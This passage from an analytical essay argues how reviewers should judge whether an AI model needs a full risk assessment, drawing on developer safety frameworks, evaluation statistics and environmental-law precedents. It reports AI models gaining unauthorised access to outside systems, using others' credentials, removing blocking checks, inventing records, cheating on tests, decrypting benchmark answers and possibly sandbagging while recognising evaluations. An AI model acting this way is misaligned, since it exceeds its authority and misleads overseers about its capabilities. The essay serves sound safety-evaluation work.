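AI companies face a similar choice when they decide which hazards their safety policies will cover. In the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI sorted dangerous capabilities into tracked and research categories. It tests new models for the tracked ones, which are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and has attached capability thresholds and safeguards to each. To be tracked, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria:

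- Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available before frontier AI, for example in 2021.
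- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could prevent it from following.

The research categories are for capabilities that fall short of these criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI listed five:

- long-range autonomy, or carrying out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction;
- sandbagging;
- autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself, resists shutdown and acquires resources;
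- undermining safeguards;
- nuclear and radiological weapons.

Most of the list concerns ways people might lose control of an AI system. OpenAI promised to develop its account of each threat, work on better tests and publish summaries where feasible, but none of those promises limits the release of a model.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the policy covers only specific dangers that someone has named and can measure. If that's right, the least understood hazards get the lightest treatment. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives the objection some support, because it describes tracked categories as established areas where the company has "mature evaluations". Even a serious hazard can therefore be left off the list because the tests for it are immature.

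OpenAI, for example, moved nuclear weapons from its tracked list to its research list partly because building one requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which makes the harm less likely. But it also explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. That limits OpenAI's testing but doesn't change what a model might contribute.

The research categories still have some practical effect. If a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI proposed either to find a test that overcomes the problem or to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's abilities. If a model reaches the "High" threshold in a tracked category, the possible responses include requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment and making sure that those safeguards would survive the model's attempts to undermine them. But the essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*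 pointed out that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. If a model was good at evading oversight but scored below every tracked threshold, that skill would trigger no fixed requirement.

Requiring measurement also has some merit. A company can't sensibly promise to add safeguards at a level of ability it can't detect, and a bad test may be worse than an admitted gap if people trust the score. OpenAI's version of the criterion is also fairly lenient, because a test of a related capability is enough and nobody has to estimate the probability of harm. The criterion is reasonable for setting capability thresholds, but it makes little sense as a condition for a full assessment, since the lack of a good test is one of the main reasons to do a full assessment.

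The research list also bears on whether a hazard is credible enough to count, because OpenAI has stated in a published policy that the capabilities on it could cause or contribute to severe harm, and has described how some of them would do so. NIH had done much the same in 1976. By Wright's reasoning, when a new model might plausibly have one of these capabilities, OpenAI should have to explain why the model doesn't raise the danger or why OpenAI has changed its view. Replying that the category is still under research would not be enough.

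OpenAI's later statements have not clearly changed how it sorts hazards. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it announced the rewrite, and The Free Press Journal reported that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document dating largely from 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes changes to monitoring, alignment and security, but no new criteria for tracking hazards. The incident was close to what OpenAI had listed as long-range autonomy 15 months earlier, because the models carried out an attack nobody had told them to make.

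### Hazards that fall off the list

A hazard can be left out even when developers can test for it. In 2023 OpenAI tracked persuasion, meaning the use of models to change people's beliefs, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy and weapons of mass destruction. It could test for persuasion at least roughly, and recent models had already reached the "medium" level, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Yet OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, and *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* complained that persuasion had not even become a research category.

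The company explained that persuasion did not fit its new definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would continue to study persuasion and investigate misuse of its products.

*Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Maynard, 2026) uses persuasion as its leading example of an "orphan risk". OpenAI still took some action on persuasion, but it no longer had published thresholds or commitments that outsiders could hold it to. Maynard compared safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. Whether a risk stayed in the companies' own policies seemed to depend on whether it could be measured and audited, how severe it was, and how much addressing it would disadvantage a company against its competitors. Harmful manipulation was missing from most of these policies,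 although companies described it fluently in legally required documents.

Manipulation returned to OpenAI's public list in May 2026, in the Frontier Governance Framework that the company wrote to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI conceded that its work on manipulation was exploratory and less developed than its work on other risks. Maynard found little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown, and attributed its return to the list to the regulators.

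The comparison rests on public documents, so it shows what companies committed to but not everything they did. Its claim about competitive cost is partly a guess at motives. It is a preprint that Maynard rewrote from a draft produced with Anthropic's Fable 5, a model from one of the companies under study. But anyone can check its account of how companies treated persuasion against the documents, and that history is enough to show the problem with relying on a developer's current list.

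By Wright's reasoning, NIH could have dropped its warning about dispersal if it had explained why it no longer believed it. OpenAI's reasons for dropping persuasion were mostly about what its policy was meant to cover, and did little to show that the hazard had gone away. A reviewer should therefore read a developer's old and current policies and compare them with the hazard lists that regulators and other developers use.

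### What makes a hazard credible

The following kinds of evidence can all exist without a direct test. None proves that a hazard is real, and each can mislead.

- A described mechanism. Someone can set out the steps from the system to the harm clearly enough for a critic to say which step is doubtful. NIH's 1976 warning did this in a few lines. A general fear that a model is too powerful does not.
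- Precedent. The harm, or an important step towards it, has happened with this system, an earlier one or a similar technology. A lack of precedent is less informative. The Third Circuit counted it in NRC's favour that nobody had ever attacked a nuclear facility from the air, but a new kind of AI system has hardly had time to acquire a record.
- Partial results. The system has performed part of the harmful task, or an evaluation has come back inconclusive. The reviewer should check that the part it performed was one of the difficult ones.
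- The developer's own admission. This may appear in a current policy, an abandoned one or the stated reason for a safeguard. It stands until the developer gives a good reason for changing its mind. Developers may respond by admitting less, so a missing admission should not count in their favour.
- Independent expert concern. The experts should know the relevant field, have no stake in the product and give reasons that others can examine.

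As a working rule, a hazard should count if it has a described mechanism and at least one of the other kinds of evidence, and if the reviewer can connect it to the system. If a mechanism has no other evidence, the reviewer should record it in writing and look at it again at the next stage. A serious incident that nobody can explain should also count, because one purpose of the assessment would be to find the mechanism.

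Autonomous replication passes this test for a highly capable model that can act over long periods, since OpenAI has described the steps and acknowledged that it could cause severe harm. The gradual loss of human skill at overseeing AI is a harder case because, although it has a mechanism and some experts take it seriously, a reviewer could rarely tie it to one model. It therefore belongs, if anywhere, in an assessment of a whole family of models.

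## What the available tests can and cannot rule out

A developer who has to respond to a credible hazard will usually point to test results. In *What Did We Actually Measure*, Batalis (2026) suggests treating an AI evaluation like any other scientific experiment, by asking what it measured and which claims the measurement supports. The second question matters more for a short finding, because a well-run test may still reveal little about the hazard.

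Capability evaluations measure what a model is able to do, such as find a security flaw. Safety evaluations, as Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines them, measure a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. A model may have the ability without the propensity, or the reverse, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

Suppose a company has built Tern, an agent model that does office and programming work using a customer's files, email and code. Some tasks take it many hours. The company accepts that on long tasks Tern might do things it isn't authorised to do, such as using a password without permission. Before release, testers give Tern 300 tasks, check what it did and find no violations. The company proposes to write a short finding.

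The hazard has real counterparts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with the internet deliberately left connected. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The test ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models, so the 21% rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. A rate that high is easy to detect, but Tern's reviewer has to worry about one too low to show up in 300 runs.

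### What 300 clean runs prove

Let p be the probability that Tern commits a violation in one run. If the runs are independent, the probability that all n runs are free of violations is (1 − p)^n. Tern would get through 300 runs without a violation 74% of the time if p were 0.1%, but only 4.9% of the time if p were 1%.

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have just a 5% chance of happening:

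(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For Tern, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1%. The company expects customers to give Tern a million tasks a year, so the clean result is compatible with up to about 10,000 violations a year.

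| Clean independent runs | 95% upper bound per run | Violations a year at the bound, for a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 100,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | about 1 in a million | about 1 |

The bound isn't an estimate of how often Tern misbehaves, and the true rate may be zero. It also doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%. To claim that, the reviewer would have to say how likely each possible rate was before the test, which is hard for an untestable hazard.

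Most violations might be trivial, such as opening the wrong folder, but the 300 runs give the same 1% bound for trivial and catastrophic violations because the testers saw neither. To show that catastrophic violations occur in fewer than one in a million runs, the company would need about three million clean runs. If each run took an hour, a thousand copies of Tern running continuously would need 125 days. One violation during those runs would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million.

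### Why even the 1% bound is too optimistic

The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent, that the tasks are a fair sample of real work, and that the testers notice every violation. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, argues that developers should state and defend such assumptions whenever they base a safety case on evaluations.

Runs are not independent when testers repeat the same few tasks. Suppose Tern's 300 runs were 30 tasks with ten attempts at each. A common correction in survey statistics divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ measures how alike those attempts are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 runs count as about 55 independent runs and the bound rises to about 5.5%. If ρ is 1, they count as 30 and the bound is about 10%. If every run is clean, the reviewer cannot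 estimate ρ because the results don't vary, so the safest course is to count distinct tasks.

Published scores often rest on fewer distinct tasks than their precision suggests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, in a safety tracker from the startup Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to improve its score at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Even if the model had never cheated, 25 unrelated scenarios could show only that fewer than about 11% of such scenarios lead it to cheat.

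Test runs can also share a fault that nobody has noticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner. According to the instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Thousands more runs in a correctly configured environment might never have revealed the behaviour.

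Unrepresentative tasks are a worse problem because no formula corrects for them. If 5% of customers' tasks will run overnight with nobody watching and the test contains no such tasks, the 300 clean runs provide no direct evidence about 50,000 tasks a year. The company is concerned about long tasks, so the test should sample those. A well-known test can also become less representative over time. Anthropic reported substantial progress on evaluations in which earlier models had resorted to blackmail, but then found other concerning behaviour by exploring new simulated deployments.

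A search for violations can miss some. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each run, and found three of the four incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar or worse severity. Most of those runs probably never gave a model the opportunity to cause such an incident, so four in 481 million is not a failure rate. For Tern, if the checkers would catch only 60% of violations, the bound is 3/(300 × 0.6), or about 1.7%.

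### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. They may give it better tools, let it reason at length, train it on similar tasks or take the best of many attempts. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that a frontier system's capabilities depend on its context, prompts, tools and connections to other systems. A low score therefore reflects the particular setup used, and someone who puts more effort into elicitation may get a higher score.

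The number of attempts alone can change a test's result. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of working. One attempt will usually fail, but 15 independent attempts will produce at least one success about 54% of the time. Gray Swan allowed up to 15 attacks when it tested for prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that a model reads. Attacks succeeded in 2.3% of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and in 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A 2.3% rate is more impressive the more attacks the test allows.

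Developers sometimes admit that their elicitation was poor. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could time harmful actions strategically to avoid detection. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company under-elicited the model so badly that it had little confidence in the result, and it had no other test to use. A reviewer should treat that result as missing. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* accuses companies more broadly of routinely under-eliciting their models and publishing too little for outsiders to tell by how much.

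Eliciting a propensity means giving the model a reason to misbehave. Tern's 300 tasks were ordinary, and the permitted route usually worked. The testers could instead block that route and leave a forbidden one open. OpenAI does this with "auditor agents", which alter a task, watch how the model responds and adapt the next attempt. The agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked progress and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

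Such a search can show that a behaviour exists, but not how often it will occur in normal use, because the auditor was deliberately looking for failures. A random sample of real tasks can estimate frequency but will probably miss rare failures. Tern's company did something in between, since its tasks were too tame to work as a search and perhaps too artificial to represent normal use.

### Tests at their ceiling

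Many early safety arguments relied on models being incompetent. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, published in January 2025, explained the reasoning: a model that does badly on a biology quiz is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon. That argument no longer holds once a model does well. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on the LAB-Bench questions about fixing errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access.

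A high score doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because the quiz was much easier than making a weapon. OpenAI's later o3 model matched or beat the experts on three of four biology evaluations, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI described the test as reaching saturation. Those results alone neither showed the hazard nor ruled it out, but OpenAI concluded that its models did not meaningfully help novices create biological threats. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* objected that OpenAI had not explained how it got from the scores to that conclusion, or what scores would have changed it.

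Measurements of performance on long tasks also have an upper limit, which matters directly for Tern. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimated in May 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A reviewer therefore can't use such a figure to show that a model is incapable of a week-long task. The 50% threshold is also unsuitable for safety, since a model that completes a dangerous task one time in 20 may still be too dangerous.

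METR's June estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored cheating, and METR did not regard the figures as robust. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model completes 40 of 100 long tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 40. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure and 50% if the evaluator drops those runs, so the scoring rule alone can put the model above or below the 50% mark. For a hazard like Tern's, the cheating may be the most important result, because a model that breaks the rules to pass a test has shown some tendency to exceed its authority. If the evaluator records those runs only as failures, the reviewer may never learn about the cheating.

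### Models that recognise tests

Models' recognition of tests seems to be affecting their behaviour in a growing share of cases. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to find cases where the model treats a situation as a test and lets that affect a substantive choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic found such cases in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the effect on the model's behaviour.

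If the same share applied to Tern, 129 of its 300 runs would be suspect. The other 171 would still give a tolerable bound of about 1.75%. But Tern may be more likely to recognise tests that offer an obvious temptation, so the remaining runs may be the least informative. The measurement of test awareness can also miss cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes and that models may have stronger hidden capabilities.

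A model can get an inflated capability score if it recognises the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to find obscure facts on the web. In some cases the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers, so its score overstated its skill at searching. On dangerous tasks, the worry is instead sandbagging, where a model does badly on purpose. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's view that a misaligned model might do this to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces.

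Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Opus 4.6 by having a model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests. The company thinks a model is unlikely to sandbag without revealing it in its written reasoning. thezvi doubts this will stay true as models improve. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 and thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment assessment. It also noted minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

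These tests are still worth running. OpenAI found that models with better scores on one evaluation also tended to behave better in real use, even though the scores did not match the real rates. Test results may therefore support the claim that Tern is safer than the company's previous model. But a short finding must say how much harm to expect, which a ranking can't establish. If the previous model's violation rate is unknown, evidence that Tern is safer offers only slight reassurance.

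### Test conditions unlike real use

Anthropic's paper of 13 November similarly explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on tests somebody built. The paper recommends changes to how developers design, run and report those tests, and several of these changes address differences between tests and ordinary use.

Tests of single messages can miss harm that develops over a conversation. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the paper as saying that people often get harmful information out of a model gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may give a bad answer by the fifth. Business Standard describes the paper's example of a user who slowly presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question seems harmless when read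 alone. Anthropic recommends simulating the whole conversation and failing the model if it gives an inappropriate response at any point.

A model is more likely to fail during a longer task, even if the user isn't trying to make it fail. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a bad response, a one-step test would find no bad response 99% of the time, but 18% of 20-step tasks and 87% of 200-step tasks would contain at least one. Tern works for hours, so the company should report failures per task and include tasks as long as those its customers will set.

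The choice of score can also mislead. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score very well on a count of refusals but fail people who need help. Similarly, Tern could keep a spotless record by giving up whenever a task became difficult. The reviewer should ask how many of the 300 tasks Tern finished, since a run that ended after ten minutes is little evidence of how it would behave in the sixth hour.

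Making tests more realistic creates its own problems. After its incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access. That was sensible, but a test without internet access can't show how a model would use it. OpenAI tries to avoid this problem by removing identifying details from real conversations and having a new model continue them, while a second model invents the responses of any tools. The second model's mistakes can still reveal to the new model that the situation is artificial.

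### When a negative result is strong

A clean result is evidence of absence only if the test would probably have found the hazard if it existed. Suppose a reviewer thinks a hazard has a 20% chance of being real before testing. If the test would miss a real hazard 90% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 18%. If the test would miss it only 5% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%. The clean result looks the same in both cases, so the reviewer needs to know how often the test misses real hazards to interpret it.

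In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the research organisation Epoch AI concluded that existing evaluations did not provide strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to make biological weapons. But it attributed this largely to how little the evaluations could reveal, and it considered the danger plausible. A company that quoted only the first conclusion would wrongly imply that the evaluations had produced evidence against the danger.

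The strongest negative results come from tests of easier skills that a dangerous task requires. If a model lacks one of those skills even after a serious attempt to help it, it almost certainly can't do the dangerous task. Suppose the worry is that Tern will break into another organisation's computers. Testers could train it on similar problems, give it good tools and many attempts, and ask it to exploit a well-known flaw on an unprotected practice machine. If it failed every time, and nothing suggested sandbagging, the reviewer could reasonably exclude that hazard.

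This argument works only if the easier skill is necessary. Failing at hacking would not show that Tern is safe around passwords, because using a password left in a file takes no hacking skill. The argument is also getting harder to make. In January 2025 the evaluations researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year", and for hacking, the incidents in which Claude models entered real systems suggest that he was about right. Finally, the argument applies only to the model as tested, because a successor, or the same model with better tools, may gain the easier skill.

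### Sorting each hazard

The reviewer can now sort each credible hazard as excluded, shown or inconclusive, and should do so in that order because a single well-documented violation outweighs a good average.

1. Write down the hazard, the conditions of use and the highest rate that a short finding could tolerate. Do this before looking at the results.
2. Check whether the model has already done the harmful thing, in a test or in use. If it has, and the record is sound, mark the hazard as shown. A dispute about why the model did it, or whether it believed it was in a simulation, is a matter for the full assessment.
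3. Look for an easier skill that the hazard requires. If the model lacks it under serious elicitation, mark the hazard as excluded for this version and these tools.
4. Otherwise, work out the upper bound, using the number of distinct tasks and allowing for violations that the checkers would miss. Mark the hazard as excluded only if the bound is below the tolerable rate, the tasks resemble real use in length and temptation, and there is good evidence that recognition of the test did not improve the result.
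5. Mark everything else as inconclusive, and record which condition failed.

Tern's company decides it could tolerate ten serious violations a year, or one in every 100,000 tasks. Nobody has seen Tern commit one, so the hazard has not been shown. Tern can read a password and type it in, so no missing skill excludes the hazard. The upper bound on its violation rate is 1% at best, a thousand times the tolerable rate, and lowering the bound to that rate would take 300,000 independent runs without a violation. The evidence on the hazard of Tern using passwords without permission is therefore inconclusive. Tern's failure on the practice machine might still exclude the hazard of it breaking into other companies' computers, so the reviewer should record the two hazards separately.

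## How much doubt should trigger a full assessment

The evidence on whether Tern would use passwords without permission is inconclusive, but the reviewer must still choose between a short finding and a full assessment. The same problem has come up in environmental law for decades, and there is still no agreed answer. American, European and Australian rules differ mainly over who must produce the evidence and what happens if nobody can.

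### The "highly uncertain" factor

In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality gave American agencies a list of ten factors for judging how severe a proposal's effects might be. One was the degree to which the possible effects are "highly uncertain or involve unique or unknown risks". The Council did not say in the list how much uncertainty was too much, or whether this factor alone could require a full impact statement.

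The Ninth Circuit held that doubt about a plan's effects could require a full assessment (*National Parks & Conservation Association v. Bruce Babbitt*, Judge Stephen Reinhardt, 2001). The National Park Service wanted to raise the limit on cruise ship entries to Glacier Bay, a national park in Alaska, from 107 each summer to 139, and later to as many as 184 if certain conditions were met. Its own assessment predicted more noise, more air pollution and a higher risk of collisions and oil spills. Officials repeatedly wrote that they did not know how badly this would affect humpback whales, sea lions or bald eagles, but they issued a short finding instead of a full assessment.

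The trial judge had accepted this, as he thought officials had thoroughly reviewed the existing information and found no evidence of a significant risk, so a modest increase could go ahead while they did more research. A developer who has run every available test and found nothing will make much the same argument.

Reinhardt disagreed. He wrote that an agency must generally prepare a full statement when the effects are highly uncertain, particularly when more data could resolve the uncertainty or spare the agency from guessing. The Park Service had promised to study the ships' effects only after letting more of them in, which he called "exactly backwards". The promise counted against the Park Service because it showed the information was probably obtainable. Cruise ships had sailed in the bay for years, so scientists could study the existing traffic and project the effects of 38 more days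 of it each season.

This put most of the burden on the agency. The objectors had to raise substantial questions about whether the plan might cause significant harm, and the agency then had to give convincing reasons why it would not. The rule was fairly new. In 1993 the same court had said that the cases cited to it did not make uncertainty enough to require a full statement.

The Park Service also relied on precautions, including speed limits and oil-spill response plans. Precautions can justify a short finding, but only with some evidence that they will work. Reinhardt contrasted the Park Service with the Forest Service, which in an earlier case had modelled the likely effects, ranked its precautions by how well they would probably work and planned what to do if they failed. The Park Service had written only that its measures "could" reduce collisions and "may" offset some of the disturbance.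 He added that a precaution's effect is particularly hard to estimate when nobody knows the size of the harm. Tern's company would have the same difficulty if it proposed to monitor Tern's use of passwords without knowing how often Tern misuses them.

The judges ordered that ship numbers return to their earlier limits until the Park Service had written the full statement, but they left the agency's new protective measures in force. They held that a cruise company's lost revenue did not outweigh the possibility of irreparable damage.

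The decision is less helpful for a hazard that no study can clarify. Reinhardt stressed that learning what the ships were doing to the bay required no new scientific developments, and acknowledged that other cases might be different. A developer could therefore argue that the ruling does not apply if a full assessment would end with the same "unknown" as the short one. The best reply is that a full assessment also covers alternatives and safeguards, which people can study even if they learn nothing more about the hazard.

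### A survey that could have missed the contamination

A company with a test result may deny that its case is uncertain. The U.S. Department of Energy took roughly that position over the Santa Susana Field Laboratory, near Los Angeles, where it and its predecessors had operated ten research reactors. At least nine nuclear accidents had occurred there, including a partial meltdown in 1959. In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Department of Energy* (2007), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, two campaign groups and the city of Los Angeles challenged the Department's short finding on its plan to clean up part of the site.

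The finding relied on a radiation survey by a contractor, Rocketdyne, in 1994 and 1995. The Environmental Protection Agency thought the survey could have missed buried contamination. The detectors reached about a foot into the ground at best, the surveyors walked too fast for the instruments to respond, and they left out a quarter of the area. The Agency asked for a new survey, and at one point the Department agreed to let the Agency conduct one, but apparently it never happened. In its final assessment, the Department conceded that some of the measurements "were not designed, or intended, to detect all potential levels of contamination", but it still used the survey.

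The Department's preferred cleanup standard allowed an extra lifetime cancer risk of 3 in 10,000 for the most exposed person. That is 300 times the Agency's default starting point for cleanups, which is 1 in a million. The Department expected the actual risk to be no more than 1 in 100,000, but that estimate is doubtful if nobody knows where all the contamination is.

The court ruled for the challengers on their claims under the National Environmental Policy Act. The facts give an AI reviewer good reason to ask what a test could have missed. A survey that can't detect anything below a foot of soil provides no evidence about what lies deeper, and Tern's 300 runs can't detect a violation rate far below 1%. Rocketdyne's survey also had methodological faults, but even a perfect survey with the same instruments would have had the same depth limit.

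About six months before the Department announced that it would prepare an assessment, an internal memo predicted a finding of no significant impact. This doesn't prove bad faith, because officials often have a fair idea of the answer before they start. Still, a reviewer should look harder at a short finding if the company had already planned its launch around getting one.

### What Congress settled in 2023

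The threshold Congress added to the Act in 2023 requires a full statement for a "reasonably foreseeable significant effect" and a short assessment where the significance of an effect "is unknown" (FindLaw, *42 U.S.C. § 4336*). It does not use the words "highly uncertain".

An agency that doesn't know how serious an effect will be can't skip review, but it can start with a short assessment instead of a full statement. That assessment must lead to either a short finding or a full statement. Congress didn't provide a third option for officials who finish the assessment and still don't know.

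A lawyer for the agency would say those officials may write a short finding. Congress required a full statement only for a reasonably foreseeable effect, and mentioned unknown effects only in the provision on short assessments. It also limited the research an agency must do, which suggests it expected some assessments to leave questions unanswered.

An opponent would answer that the assessment must give the basis for a finding of no significant impact, and that a lack of knowledge cannot be that basis. An effect can also be reasonably foreseeable without being certain. The text does not assign a burden of proof. The opponent's reading better fits the purpose of a short finding, but the agency's reading is close enough to the wording that a deferential court could accept it.

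The limit on research would matter a great deal to Tern's company because it exempts the company from studies that cost too much, take too long or are not essential to a choice among alternatives. If each run took an hour, a thousand copies of Tern could finish the 300,000 runs needed to reach the tolerable rate in under two weeks. But the company would also have to write 300,000 different realistic tasks, which it could fairly call unreasonable. The research also might not be essential. If the company could offer a version of Tern with no access to passwords, the reviewer could compare the two versions without knowing the exact violation rate.

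### Cockle fishing and the rule-out standard

The European Union applies a rule-out standard to its protected nature sites. The European Court of Justice's *Waddenvereniging and Vogelbeschermingsvereniging* (2004), usually called Waddenzee, concerned licences for mechanical cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea, a protected bird area in the Netherlands. Two conservation groups argued that the fishing permanently damaged the seabed and took food from oystercatchers and eider ducks. Most available studies did not clearly show a significant effect.

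The EU's Habitats Directive requires an "appropriate assessment" of any plan or project "likely" to have a significant effect on a protected site. The Court held that authorities must carry out this assessment unless they can exclude, "on the basis of objective information", a significant effect from the plan or project, either alone or together with others. Doubt about the absence of harm is therefore enough to require an assessment. Objectors do not have to prove that harm is probable, even though the word "likely" might suggest that they do.

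The test for permission is stricter. Authorities may approve a project only if they have made certain, beyond reasonable scientific doubt, that it will not adversely affect the integrity of the site. The Directive makes an exception for a project that has no alternative and must go ahead for imperative reasons of overriding public interest, provided the government compensates for the damage to the wider network of sites. The Court was answering questions from a Dutch court, so it did not rule on whether these particular licences were lawful.

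A reviewer of AI systems can adopt the European test for requiring an assessment without also adopting the test for granting permission. The permission test requires removing reasonable scientific doubt, which nobody can do for an untestable hazard, so applying it to such hazards would come close to banning advanced AI.

Even the assessment test would be unworkable if it applied to every conceivable effect of every project. In Europe, the test covers only sites that a government has chosen to protect. An effect counts as significant only if it is likely to undermine the site's conservation objectives, so a cockle boat that briefly startles a few birds would not normally trigger an assessment. An AI rule needs comparable limits, so the reviewer should decide which harms are serious enough to count, and what rate of them is tolerable, before anyone starts testing.

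The Dutch government had argued that the fishing was an existing activity because it had gone on for years without becoming more intensive. The Court replied that each annual licence could still count as a separate project. AI developers could make the Dutch government's argument about frequent model updates. Each update may look minor, but after a year the model may be able to do things that nobody has reviewed.

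### Telstra and the need for evidence of a threat

Australian law starts from the precautionary principle. According to the law firm Maddocks, federal legislation defines this to mean that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when there are threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The definition leaves open what counts as a threat, and if any fear qualifies, the principle could block almost anything.

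Justice Brian Preston, the chief judge of the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, addressed this question in *Telstra v Hornsby* (2006). The telephone company Telstra wanted to put two antennas on the roof of a recreation club in Cheltenham, a Sydney suburb with poor mobile coverage. Residents feared that electromagnetic energy from the antennas would harm their health. The local council refused permission, although its officers had recommended approval.

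*Getting connected with the precautionary principle* (Bateman and Cashmere, 2006) explains that Preston set two conditions for taking precautions: a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, and scientific uncertainty about that damage. Scientific evidence must support the threat but need not prove that the harm will happen. Preston suggested checking whether anyone has produced scientifically reasonable scenarios or models of the harm. A decision-maker judging how serious the harm is can consider how far it would spread, how long it would last, and whether anyone could manage or reverse it.

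If both conditions hold, the burden of proof shifts to the developer. The decision-maker must assume that the threat is real until the developer shows that it does not exist or is negligible. Pain, who was a judge of the same court, and Holcombe give the same account in *Judgments on Environmental Law in Australia*. The project may still go ahead, because the possible damage is only one of the factors the decision-maker must weigh. Any precaution must be proportionate to the threat.

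The burden never shifted in Telstra's case. Expert witnesses, including one court-appointed expert, said that the antennas' emissions "would not conceivably cause any adverse biological health effect". The council relied mainly on objectors who were not experts. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP, 2006) notes that the emissions also complied with the public health standard. Preston found no threat of serious or irreversible damage and approved the antennas, subject to conditions.

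The antennas would probably have avoided a full assessment under the European test as well, because expert evidence ruled out the harm. When there is little evidence either way, the European test treats that as a reason to assess, whereas Preston's test lets the project proceed without special precautions until someone produces evidence of a threat.

Preston gave little weight to residents' fears because no reasonable evidence supported them. Reinhardt gave public opposition more weight. The Park Service had received about 450 comments on its plan, roughly 85% of which favoured reducing ship traffic instead, and he treated the controversy as a separate reason for a full statement. But he thought it more important that the comments exposed weaknesses in the data. An AI reviewer should likewise look for evidence in objections, since a well-organised campaign can produce thousands of messages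 about a harmless product.

Preston's conditions apply to any precaution, from moving an antenna to refusing permission altogether. They can reasonably serve as a trigger for a full assessment, because studying a danger is itself a precaution. Preston (2017), in *The Judicial Development of the Precautionary Principle*, traced the principle to West German environmental policy of the 1970s, which called for detecting dangers early as well as acting despite uncertainty. A study is also easier to justify as proportionate than a ban.

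### American law in late 2026

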